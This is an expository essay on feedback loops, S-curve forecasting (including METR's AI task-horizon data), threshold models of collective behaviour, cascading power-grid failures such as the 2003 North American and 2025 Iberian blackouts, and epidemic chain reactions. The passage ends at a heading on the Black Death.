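Do the Math's *The Magic of Feedback* (2026) describes an idealised amplifier that multiplies the difference between its two inputs by a million. If a hundredth of the output is subtracted from the incoming signal, the overall gain is 1,000,000/(1 + 10,000), or 99.99. If the amplifier then deteriorates and multiplies by only 500,000, the overall gain is still 99.98. The feedback removes nearly all of the amplification, but it keeps the gain almost constant when the amplifier changes. Delay can undermine this stability, because a late correction may push the output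 too far the other way, as when somebody adjusts a shower that responds slowly.

A bottleneck is a step that does not speed up with the rest of the loop. If one trip round a loop takes ten days, and growth can shorten nine of them but not the tenth, the loop can never run more than ten times faster. If each trip can also multiply the output by no more than some fixed factor, the doubling time cannot keep shrinking, and growth that was accelerating becomes exponential at best. The delayed neutrons were a bottleneck in Fermi's pile. Growth speeds up again if a bottleneck disappears, as this one would have if R had risen above about 1.01.

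### Why early growth does not reveal its ceiling

The start of an S-curve looks nearly the same as an exponential. Take three processes that start at 1 with r equal to 1, one with a ceiling of 1,000, one with a ceiling of 10,000, and one with no ceiling. At time 3 they have reached 19.7, 20.0 and 20.1. Distinguishing the lowest from the others would require measurements accurate to within about 2 percent. By time 10 they have reached about 960, 6,900 and 22,000.

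The ceiling slows growth only in proportion to how much of it the process has used up. At 2 percent of the ceiling, the growth rate is 2 percent lower than it would be without one, and ordinary errors in the data easily hide so small a change. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) estimated the ceiling, K, from data that covered only the early and middle part of a logistic curve, and found that an extremely wide range of values was consistent with the data.

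Choosing an S-curve in advance does not solve the problem. A computer will find a best-fitting ceiling, but *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) warns that its precision comes from the choice of curve and not from the data. In the paper's example of a new technology spreading, the first buyers are enthusiasts, while the ceiling depends on people who are slow to adopt anything. If the two groups behave differently, early sales contain no information about the ceiling. Some forecasters must also estimate the growth exponent, p, and small changes in p greatly alter the predicted final size, as *Transmission dynamics and control of COVID-19 in Chile, March-October, 2020* notes.

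Researchers disagree about AI progress for the same reason. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled human. It estimates the length of task that each model can complete with a 50% success rate, and has fitted an exponential to the results. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves to METR's data instead and projects a plateau in the near future, but none had appeared by that spring. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. By May, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure, though an S-curve with a higher ceiling would fit those results too.

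## Thresholds: when one more push changes the whole system

A system with thresholds can stay almost still through many pushes and then change completely after one more, whereas exponential and S-curve growth change pace gradually. Such sudden changes happen in crowds because people often wait to see what others do before they act.

### A riot of one hundred or of one

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people milling around in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins. With two people rioting, the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

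If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks the window. But everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters and sees only one, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51, and participation has fallen from 100 people to one.

A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals wanted from what the group did. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives a more extreme case, in which all 100 people have a threshold of 1. Everybody is eager to act, but nobody will go first, so nothing happens.

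The first crowd works like the row of dominoes. Each new rioter brings in exactly one more, so R is 1 at every step. Removing one domino near the start has the same effect as changing the one threshold.

### Finding where participation settles

For larger or less tidy crowds, there is a quicker method than following each person. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, with thresholds now expressed as shares of the crowd. If a share r is rioting at one moment, the share rioting at the next is F(r), because those are the people whose thresholds have been met. Participation stops changing when

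F(r) = r.

On a graph, these resting points lie where the curve F crosses the diagonal. Where the curve is above the diagonal, more people are willing to riot than are rioting, so the riot grows until it reaches the first crossing.

The slope of the curve at a crossing is the factor that multiplies a small change in participation. The resting point is therefore stable if the slope is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1.

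Granovetter applied the method to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. He kept the average fixed and increased the standard deviation. As the standard deviation approached 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, and just above 12.2 the number jumped to nearly 100.

At the smaller spreads, the curve crosses the diagonal three times. The riot stops at the lowest crossing and never reaches the highest, near 100. As the spread grows, the lowest and middle crossings move together, meet at a single point and disappear. Nothing then stops the riot before it reaches the highest crossing. Individuals barely differ between the crowds just below and just above a standard deviation of 12.2, so someone comparing the two would be unlikely to notice the difference that lets the riot grow.

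### How rare a one-person cascade is

Granovetter's first crowd has exactly one person at every threshold, which almost never happens by chance. He also considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where thresholds are evenly spread between 0 and 99 percent. About 37 percent of these crowds contain no instigator. Another 14 percent contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. So just over half of the crowds end with at most one rioter, even though they come from the same city as the crowds that riot.

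Chance of this kind could also make people in big cities look more willing to riot than they are. If each incident has a 10 percent chance of becoming a large riot, a city with ten incidents has a 65 percent chance of at least one large riot. Granovetter suggested that this might explain why American cities with larger Black populations had more disorders in the 1960s, even if individuals there were no more willing to riot than people elsewhere.

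In *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*, the physicist Fontanari (2026) calculated the chance that everyone joins a cascade when one instigator is certain to act and everyone else's threshold is random. In a population of N people, the cascade can reach everybody only if the lowest of the other thresholds is no more than 1/N, the second lowest no more than 2/N, and so on. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance that everyone joins is exactly 1/N, or one in a hundred for a crowd of 100 and one in a million for a city of a million.

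In a group of N people, the average share that joins is about √(π/2N), or some 12 people out of 100 and about 1,250 out of a million. In about 37 percent of cases nobody follows the instigator, and a few large cascades account for most of the average.

The 37 percent matches the figure for a fission chain with R equal to 1 because, with evenly spread thresholds, each new participant also leads one more person to join, on average. If people with very low thresholds are half as common, R starts at 0.5 and the average cascade in Fontanari's model involves two people, however large the population. If thresholds follow a bell curve, very low values are rarer still, and the chance that one person sets off a large cascade falls exponentially as the population grows.

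These results assume that people obey their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko let people make occasional mistakes, joining too early or dropping out when they would normally have stayed. The chance of a mistake was highest near a person's threshold and averaged about 3 percent. They simulated crowds of 100 people whose thresholds had Granovetter's average of 25 and standard deviation of 12.2. A quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled when people obeyed their thresholds exactly, but all of them reached full participation within 25 steps when people made mistakes.

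A missing threshold stops a cascade only if nobody acts early, and in a large crowd somebody usually does. Crowds of 1,000 became predictable after only 10 steps, while groups of 10 were still hard to predict after 100. The sharp contrast between Granovetter's two crowds therefore depends partly on his strict rule that nobody acts early, and it is a better guide to small groups or quick decisions than to large crowds with time to wait. But mistakes also made some outcomes less predictable. In crowds with too few instigators to start a riot, someone occasionally became one by mistake, and some cascades succeeded that would otherwise certainly have failed.

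### Who can be tipped by one neighbour

In Granovetter's square, everybody sees everybody else and gives each person equal weight. He knew this was unrealistic. Suppose 48 people out of 100 are rioting, and somebody with a threshold of 50 percent has 20 friends there, 15 of them rioting. If friends count double, this person in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. When Granovetter added friendships at random to his first crowd, the most common result was one rioter instead of 100.

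*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) describes people who each have a limited number of neighbours and act once a certain fraction of them have acted. If that fraction is 18 percent, someone with five neighbours acts as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20 percent, but someone with six needs two, because one in six is only about 17 percent. Watts calls people "vulnerable" if one neighbour acting is enough to make them act.

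In a large, sparse network, the instigator's neighbours are unlikely to know anyone else who has already acted. Only vulnerable people can spread the cascade at this stage, and they have to be linked to one another. Scattered through the network, they would each be tipped and the cascade would go no further. Watts's condition for a large cascade amounts to

R = Σ k(k − 1)vₖpₖ / z > 1.

Here pₖ is the share of people with k neighbours, vₖ is the chance that such a person is vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. The probability that a random link leads to someone with k neighbours is kpₖ/z, since well-connected people are at the end of more links. That person is vulnerable with probability vₖ and, if so, can influence k − 1 others.

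For a random network with the 18 percent threshold, the formula gives these values:

| Average number of neighbours | R at the start of a cascade |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 5.5 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

A cascade has too few paths to follow when people have very few links. When they have many, one active neighbour is too small a fraction of the total to persuade most of them. This second limit exists because people respond to the fraction of their neighbours who are active. If one active neighbour were always enough, as one contact can be enough to pass on an infection, adding links would only help the cascade.

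A large cascade starts among vulnerable people but can spread well beyond them. Once many of them have acted, other people have several active neighbours and join too. In simulations with 10,000 people, large cascades typically spread through the whole connected part of the network, even when the vulnerable cluster was small.

Large cascades are harder to foresee near the upper limit than near the lower one. Near the lower limit, cascades of all sizes occur, and their sizes follow the same S^(−3/2) rule as critical fission chains. Near the upper limit, almost every cascade stops after a few people, but a rare one reaches nearly everybody. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 people with an average of 6.14 neighbours, slightly beyond the limit that the formula gives for an infinite network. One trial produced a cascade through the whole system, though someone who had seen only the other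 999 would have had good reason to think the network was stable.

The best-connected people are much more likely than others to set off a large cascade in sparse networks, but they have little advantage near the upper limit, because nearly everyone there has a similar number of links. Watts had no data on the sizes of real cascades to test either prediction. He used random networks because they are easy to analyse, not because they resemble real ones. His model also leaves out failure by overload.

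### Committed minorities

Few campaigns depend on one instigator. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, asked what happens when a share c of the population takes part whatever anyone else does. Participation then settles where

r = c + (1 − c)F(r).

In their main example, the other people's thresholds form a symmetrical hump around 50 percent, with F(x) = 3x² − 2x³. The equation gives these results for a very large population:

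| Committed share | Participation settles at | Participation that would carry everyone else along |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | above 50% |
| 5% | 6% | above 44% |
| 10% | 17% | above 33% |
| 11% | 22% | above 28% |
| 12% | 100% | already passed |

Raising the committed share from 10 to 11 percent adds about 6 percentage points to participation, while raising it from 11 to 12 percent adds 78. The tipping point is a committed share of one ninth, or 11.1 percent. There, the stable level of participation and the level needed to draw in everyone else meet at 25 percent, and beyond that point both disappear. Organisers who judged their progress by participation would see modest gains until just before the change.

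In a small population, the random mix of thresholds makes this tipping point less sharp. The range over which the share of committed people leaves the outcome uncertain is inversely proportional to the square root of the population, so it is ten times wider for 100 people than for 10,000.

Damon Centola and colleagues tested the idea on people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They placed 194 participants in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, paired members saw a photograph of a face and each suggested a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers brought in confederates who always used a different one.

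Minorities of about 25 percent or more got most or all of the other members to switch names, while smaller minorities failed. One confederate is 3 to 5 percent of a group this small, so the results from ten groups locate the tipping point only roughly. They do show that real people can produce the abrupt change that the models predict.

Centola's group expected the critical share to vary between settings, and later mathematics supports this. Ishikawa and Fontanari also examined thresholds distributed as F(x) = x^α. When α is above 1, the committed share needed to bring in everyone is 1 − 1/α, which is 25 percent if α is 4/3 and 50 percent if α is 2. If enough people have thresholds close to 100 percent, no committed minority can bring in everyone.

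The experiment also made change unusually easy in one respect, because participants had no reason to prefer one name to another once others had switched. People who benefit from an existing convention, or believe in it, would probably hold out longer. The 25 percent figure therefore describes one kind of coordination game, and a campaigner cannot assume it applies to a law or a religious custom.

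### Two stable states

A system pushed past a threshold sometimes stays in its new state after the push is removed. A light switch, for example, gives a little under gentle pressure and springs back when released, but slightly more pressure snaps it into its other position, where it stays. The switch has two stable states, and returning it takes a push in the opposite direction.

The hump-shaped thresholds in the first table row behave the same way. Ishikawa and Fontanari's model does not let people leave once they have joined, but the equation also shows what would happen if they could. Suppose a committed group of 12 percent has brought in everybody, and its members then become no more committed than everyone else. Participation stays at 100 percent, because everyone can see that everyone else is still taking part. It would collapse only if something pushed it below 50 percent.

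With no committed members, both 0 and 100 percent are stable, and the population's history determines which one it is in. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Because of it, knowing every threshold and the present conditions is not enough to predict the system's state.

Tipping can happen without a jump. If F(x) = x², participation settles at c/(1 − c), which is 33 percent when the committed share is 25 percent, 67 percent when it is 40 percent, and 100 percent when it is half. Participation rises continuously, and faster and faster, as the committed share grows, and there is no second stable state where it could get stuck.

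How much people differ can determine whether a network responds gradually or suddenly. In *A Continuous Threshold Model of Cascade Dynamics*, Zhong and Leonard (2019) studied a chain of three clusters, with easily persuaded people at one end, reluctant people at the other and neutral people between them. The average threshold was 50 percent in every case they compared. The network responded gradually to an innovation when the two ends differed only a little, but jumped when the end clusters were large enough and different enough.

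Shallow lakes can also have two stable states, clear and turbid, each of which maintains itself through positive feedback. In clear water, enough light reaches the bottom for plants to grow. The plants hold the sediment in place and shelter tiny animals that eat algae, which keeps the water clear. In turbid water, the plants get too little light, and without them the mud and algae keep the water turbid. Extra phosphorus, usually from sewage or farmland, feeds the algae and can push a clear lake past the point where its plants survive.

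Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands went through this change in both directions, as Scheffer and colleagues describe in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (2001). Its underwater meadows disappeared in the late 1960s and early 1970s as phosphorus rose. Phosphorus later fell, but the meadows returned only in the 1990s, when its concentration was well below the level at which they had disappeared.

The record of one lake cannot prove that phosphorus alone caused the delay, because other conditions, such as the number of fish, may also have changed over two decades. But hysteresis would produce such a delay. In a lake like Veluwe, managers who wait until the water turns cloudy have to remove much more phosphorus than if they had acted earlier to keep it clear. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, which can give a warning.

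## Cascading failures: when one breakdown overloads the rest

When a power line fails, the electricity it was carrying moves at once to other lines and brings them closer to their limits. Watts's model of cascades on networks leaves out this kind of failure by overload, which spreads differently from persuasion.

### Sharing the load

Imagine five parallel lines, each with a capacity of 100 units and carrying 80, or 400 in all. If one fails, the other four carry 100 each. That is their limit, but none of them trips (disconnects automatically to protect itself), and customers notice nothing. If each line had been carrying 85, or 425 in all, the same failure would have left the other four with 106.25 each, and all of them would have tripped. If one of those four tripped slightly before the rest, the last three would have to carry about 142 each.

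The tipping load is therefore 80. With n lines of capacity C, the group survives one failure if each line carries no more than C(n − 1)/n. That limit is half of each line's capacity for two lines and 90 percent for ten. To survive two failures at once, the five lines could carry only 60 each. Grid operators generally plan for the loss of any single part, a rule engineers call N−1.

One weak line lowers the tipping load for the whole group. Suppose one of the five can carry only 85. If another line fails while each is carrying 70, the other four have to carry 87.5 each. The weak line trips, which leaves the last three with about 117 each, and they trip too. The weak line reduces total capacity by only 3 percent, but it lowers the tipping load from 80 to 68.

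Extra load spreads unevenly across the lines in a real grid. Power takes every available path, but more of it flows along the paths that impede it least, so a few lines and transformers can receive most of the extra load. FERC/NERC (2012), a joint investigation by the US energy regulator and the organisation that sets grid reliability standards, describes a case in southern California. On 8 September 2011, the loss of a major line serving San Diego instantly redirected power through equipment further north, where it overloaded three transformers and another transmission route.

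### North America, 14 August 2003

The North American blackout of 2003 began in northern Ohio, in the area served by the electricity company FirstEnergy. At 2:14 p.m., the software that warned the company's operators of faults stopped working. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the operators received no new alarms after that and took more than 90 minutes to suspect why.

Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of the company's high-voltage lines failed after sagging into overgrown trees. The first was carrying less than half its rated load, so overload did not start the sequence. But each failure moved power onto other lines, and a line that carries more current heats up, expands and sags further. Smaller lines then began to trip.

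At about 4:06 p.m., the Sammis–Star line, another important route into northern Ohio, tripped under its load. NERC judged that the cascade was hard or impossible to stop after that. Northern Ohio began to draw huge amounts of power counter-clockwise around Lake Erie, which spread the disturbance east, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. By 4:13 most of the affected area had lost power.

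The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimated that the blackout affected 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

A line touching a tree triggered the blackout. The standing conditions included other overgrown trees, the load on the remaining lines and the broken alarm. The alarm's failure did not make any line fail, but it left the operators unaware that they needed to act. Alison Silverstein, one of the investigators, told the Los Angeles Times that the failure would have stayed local if FirstEnergy had cut off 1,500 megawatts of demand in northern Ohio, about 2.4 percent of what the blackout eventually cut off.

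The operators in Ohio had an hour between the first line failure and the loss of Sammis–Star. Like the reaction in Fermi's pile, the cascade was at first slow enough for people to control. But the operators had no working alarm, while Fermi's group had counters that clicked faster as the reaction grew.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Spain's operators had much less time in 2025. The cascade went from the first sharp rise in voltage to a complete blackout in about 90 seconds, and its mechanism was almost the reverse of an overload.

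The voltage of a grid depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between lines and equipment without delivering net energy. Lightly loaded lines produce it, which raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. If a generator that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises, and other generators may then disconnect to protect their equipment.

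Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes two episodes in the half hour before the collapse when power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France calmed these oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage was low during the oscillations. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reports in its briefing on the official investigation, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), that only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32 p.m. Staff had to switch the rest on manually and ran out of time.

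The two accounts give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces start to disconnect, removing another 928 megawatts |
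| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, shuts down |

The Granada and Badajoz trips were 19 seconds apart, and the next group followed about a second later. Digital Substation puts the final loss at 25,638 megawatts of demand in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, all the demand on both countries' mainland grids. The 355 megawatts lost near Granada was about 1 percent of that total. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain.

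The Granada transformer is the obvious candidate for the trigger, but the voltage had already been rising for almost a minute. Someone could equally choose the fall in wind and solar output at 12:32. The investigators did not name a single root cause, and the conditions they describe explain much more than either event:

- Spanish rules had wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When they generated less, they also absorbed less, just as the voltage was rising.
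- Several large conventional power stations did not control voltage as much as the rules required, and they faced no financial penalty for this. EPRG (2026), an energy research group at Cambridge, adds that only ten such stations were providing dynamic voltage support that day, few of them in the south, where the trips began.
- Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while most of Europe stops at 420. Some generators had to stay connected only up to 435, which left no margin at all.
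- Some plants had protection settings that disconnected them earlier than the rules allowed. Modern Power Systems reports that the grid voltage was 417.9 kilovolts when the Granada transformer tripped, which was within even the stricter European limit.

The grid's automatic defences worked as designed but did not stop the cascade. They disconnected customers when the grid's frequency fell, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. But disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The official panel concluded that these defences could not interrupt a fast cascade driven by high voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the cascade as the first event of its kind.

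Engineers can rerun a blackout in simulation and change one condition at a time. The panel found that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia, the resistance to sudden changes that heavy spinning generators provide, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

According to WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025’* (2026), the panel could not establish why some generators disconnected, because their owners had no fault records. The exact order of many events was also hard to determine, because they happened close together and the clocks recording them were imprecise. These gaps matter more for assigning responsibility than for understanding the mechanism, since the voltage rose after each disconnection, whatever its cause.

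Both cascades involved positive feedback, in which each failure worsened the condition that was causing the failures. Lines in Ohio failed because they carried too much power, and each failure shifted more onto the remaining lines. The lines in Spain carried too little, and each disconnection reduced their load further. A safeguard against one kind of cascade can therefore be useless against another, or even make it worse.

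### Networks that depend on one another

Power stations need communication networks to control them, and communication networks need electricity. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) studied this kind of dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. Their example was a September 2003 blackout in Italy, when power stations shut down and disabled parts of a communication network, which caused more stations to shut down.

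In the model, each node in one network has a partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still linked to the main connected part of its own network. Removing some nodes cuts others off from the main part. The partners of all these nodes fail, which cuts off more nodes in the second network, and the damage passes back and forth until it stops or no working nodes are left.

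For a single random network, the share of nodes that still work at the end, P, satisfies

P = p(1 − e^(−kP)),

where p is the share that survives the initial damage and k is the average number of links per node. The bracket is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working part. With two interdependent networks of the same kind, a node and its partner must both have such a link, so the bracket is squared:

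P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

That square makes the collapse sudden. Suppose that nodes have four links on average. A single network shrinks gradually as it loses nodes, and its main part disappears only when 75 percent are gone. In the interdependent pair, removing 38 percent of nodes leaves 37 percent working, but removing 39 percent leaves none. A single network that lost 39 percent of its nodes would still have 54 percent working.

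Real networks are usually less fragile than this, because a control centre with batteries or a generator doesn't fail as soon as its power supply does. But backups are not always enough. Power Magazine reports that during the Iberian blackout, the transmission operators' own systems kept working, but voice communication failed at distribution companies and power stations, which slowed the restoration of power.

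### The plateau before collapse

A network whose nodes depend on one another can also deteriorate almost invisibly for some time before it collapses. Xue, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions*, simulated a square grid in which each node is linked to its neighbours and also depends on one other node within a distance r. They removed nodes at random and followed the cascade step by step.

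When a node could depend on any other, however far away, a system at the point of collapse went through a long plateau. During the plateau, R was close to 1, so the damage neither died out nor accelerated. It accumulated throughout the system until the whole network collapsed within a couple of steps. The number of steps in the plateau was proportional to the cube root of the number of nodes, so a network with 1,000 times as many nodes would have a plateau ten times as long. Earlier experiments on layered superconductors, in which heat carries failures from one layer to another, found the same relation.

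When dependencies had a limited range, the whole network could collapse even though R was well below 1 during the plateau. With r at 50, each of the first 15 or so steps removed only about one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 nodes. But those failures were concentrated in one area and eventually opened a hole there. Nodes at the hole's edge failed because they had lost too many of the nodes they needed, and the hole spread across the whole grid.

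The rule that chains with R below 1 die out assumes that each event leaves conditions unchanged for the others. In the simulated grid, each failure weakened its surroundings, so this result does not contradict the rule. To an operator counting failures across the whole system, the cascade would have seemed to be ending, and it would have taken a map to see that the failures were clustering. When dependencies had a range below 8, the collapse was gradual rather than sudden. The simulation had no operators, repairs or electrical loads, so it is unclear how well any of this describes a real power grid.

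### Do systems drive themselves to the edge?

The five-line grid is dangerous only when its load is above 80, and a chain reaction produces events of every size only when R is close to 1. It would be a strange coincidence if many real systems happened to be near such points. The physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed in *Self-organized criticality* (1987) that some systems instead move to the critical point by themselves.

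A well-known example of a cascade is a simulated sandpile. In its standard version, grains fall one at a time onto random squares of a board. A square that holds four grains topples and sends one to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains that cross the edge leave the board.

The first grains have little effect, but the pile fills until, on average, as many grains leave as arrive. The pile grows when avalanches carry too few grains off the edge, which makes later avalanches larger, and it shrinks when they carry off too many. This negative feedback keeps the pile near the critical point, where most added grains do very little but an identical one occasionally sets off an avalanche across the whole board.

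A power grid could work in a similar way. Running the five lines at 75 instead of 60 delivers 25 percent more electricity with the same equipment, and the lines still survive any single failure. Growing demand and pressure to save money push the load up, and after a large blackout engineers add capacity, lowering the load per line again. Bouchaud argues more generally that efficiency and resilience are often incompatible, because the spare capacity that protects a system looks like waste until something goes wrong.

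Records of past blackouts offer some support. *Evidence for self-organized criticality in a time series of electric power system blackouts* (2004), by Benjamin Carreras and colleagues, examined 15 years of North American blackouts. Among large blackouts, frequency fell with size roughly in proportion to a fixed power of size, a relationship called a power law. Very large blackouts were therefore far more common than a bell curve would predict. The pattern resembled that of a sandpile model.

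But a power law is weak evidence for this mechanism. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2009), Aaron Clauset and colleagues analyzed 211 American blackouts and found that a power law fitted the largest ones well. However, they could not rule out a log-normal distribution, which can arise without a critical point when many independent factors multiply one another.

Even a genuine power law has several possible causes. Bouchaud discusses the proposal that large swings in an economy come from shocks to a few very large firms, which would produce a wide range of outcomes without failures spreading from one firm to another. Similarly, blackouts might vary in size partly because cities vary in size.

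Bouchaud also shows that a system can produce a power law by repeatedly passing through the critical point without staying there. In his version of the sandpile, R rises slowly until a landslide resets it to zero. Avalanches of size S are common only while R is within about 1/√S of 1, and the share of time the pile spends in that range is proportional to S^(−1/2). Multiplying this by the usual S^(−3/2) gives an avalanche frequency proportional to S^(−2). The landslides that reset the pile are in addition to these avalanches, so the very largest events are more frequent than one would expect from the smaller ones.

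The sizes of past blackouts are therefore not enough to show that grids naturally evolve toward a state where large failures are likely. A better test would track a grid's spare capacity over decades to see whether it shrinks in quiet years and recovers after large failures. It may not recover after smaller ones. Power Magazine notes that the causes of the Iberian blackout closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in southeastern Europe, which had already led to recommendations on voltage control.

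## Epidemics: from one infection to millions

An epidemic is a chain reaction in which each event is an infection. The fissions in Fermi's pile used up almost none of the uranium, but an epidemic quickly reduces the number of people left to infect, because those who recover usually cannot catch the same disease again for some time.

### From the first case to the peak

*Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* defines R as the average number of people one case infects when everybody is susceptible (able to catch the disease). If only a share s of the population is susceptible, the average falls to R × s, because some contacts that would have spread the disease are with immune people.

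Suppose that a disease with an R of 3 and a generation time of five days reaches a city of a million people, none of them immune. Everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and nobody behaves differently because of the disease. If the first case does not die out, the epidemic typically runs like this:

| Day | New infections | Share still susceptible | R × susceptible share |
|---|---|---|---|
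| 0 | 1 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 25 | 243 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 45 | 19,000 | 97% | 2.9 |
| 55 | 137,000 | 78% | 2.3 |
| 60 | 263,000 | 52% | 1.5 |
| 65 | 282,000 | 23% | 0.7 |
| 70 | 134,000 | 10% | 0.3 |
| 75 | 33,000 | 7% | 0.2 |

New infections nearly triple every five days until about day 50, when only one person in twelve has had the disease. The peak comes around day 65. In that generation the susceptible share, s, falls from 52 to 23 percent, passing one third, where each case causes one new case on average (R × s = 3 × 1/3 = 1). Near the peak, infections grow more slowly than R × s implies, because several infectious people often expose the same susceptible person.

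The disease keeps spreading after the peak because so many people are infectious then. About 94 percent of the city eventually catches it, although it would not have grown if 67 percent had been immune at the start.

The other 6 percent escape by luck. Let q be the share that escapes. Each person is then exposed to infection R(1 − q) times on average, and the chance of never being exposed is e^(−R(1 − q)). This gives q = e^(R(q − 1)), the same equation that gave the chance of a chain reaction dying out. With R at 3, a single introduction of the disease also has a 6 percent chance of dying out, if everyone is equally likely to spread it.

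The generation time affects the dates but not the totals. If it were ten days, the epidemic would peak around day 130, and health workers would have twice as long to respond. A lower R would slow the epidemic and also reduce the total. With an R of 1.5, about 58 percent of the city would catch the disease.

An epidemic can also end while most people are still susceptible, if they have less contact with each other. *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province* (Pekar, Worobey and colleagues, 2021) describes how the closure of Wuhan on 23 January 2020 and other measures across China eventually stopped sustained local transmission of COVID-19. Those measures lowered R by reducing contact. The great majority of the population had never caught the virus, so it could spread again whenever contact resumed.

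### A few people cause most infections

The city example assumes that everyone spreads the disease equally, but in many real epidemics most infected people pass it to nobody and a few pass it to dozens. In 2005, James Lloyd-Smith and colleagues measured this unevenness with contact-tracing records from eight diseases. They summarised it in a dispersion parameter, k, which is smaller when spreading is more uneven. They estimated k at 0.16 for SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003.

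In their model, the variance of the number of people each case infects is R + R²/k. With R at 3, it is close to 3 when k is very large and about 59 when k is 0.16. The chance that an introduction dies out becomes the smallest solution of

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k),

which turns into the earlier equation as k grows. The difference is large even though the average case infects three people in both columns:

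| With R = 3 | Everyone spreads alike | As uneven as SARS (k = 0.16) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that infect nobody | 5% | 62% |
| Introductions that die out | 6% | 76% |
| Average new infections in the fifth generation, if any | about 260 | about 1,010 |

A disease that spreads unevenly usually dies out after an introduction. When it survives, it grows faster than one that spreads evenly, because most surviving outbreaks are those in which somebody infected many people early on. If a disease spreads as unevenly as SARS, ten separate introductions still have a 93 percent chance of producing at least one lasting outbreak.

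COVID-19 may spread slightly more unevenly. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put k at about 0.1 and estimated that roughly 10 percent of cases could cause 80 percent of further infections. That estimate relied on early counts of imported and local cases, and any mild cases that countries missed would have distorted it.

SARS spread abroad largely through one hotel. It had been circulating in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong since November 2002 and had mostly stayed there. According to the Taipei Times (2004), a doctor named Liu from Guangzhou, the provincial capital, arrived in Hong Kong on 21 February 2003 and took a room on the ninth floor of the Metropole Hotel. He was already ill, entered hospital the next day and died on 4 March. At least 16 people who had stayed on or visited his floor caught the disease, although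 none reported direct contact with him.

Hong Kong's health director announced the link on 19 March. *Pneumonia traced to hotel guest* (2003), the government's report of her briefing, lists the first seven known patients: three from Singapore, two from Canada, one from mainland China and one from Hong Kong. The three from Singapore were women who fell ill after flying home. According to Fox News (2015), Singapore's health ministry said all 34 of the country's SARS patients had been in contact with them. The Hong Kong man started an outbreak of more than 100 cases at the Prince of Wales Hospital. One of the hospital's patients then spread the disease to more than 300 residents of a housing estate.

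The Taipei Times reports that the World Health Organization believed most SARS cases outside China could be traced to the Metropole hotel. The doctor had probably infected people in Guangzhou too, but at the Metropole he shared a corridor with people who were about to fly to several countries, so his illness had much wider consequences than it would have had in a local guesthouse.

### The Black Death

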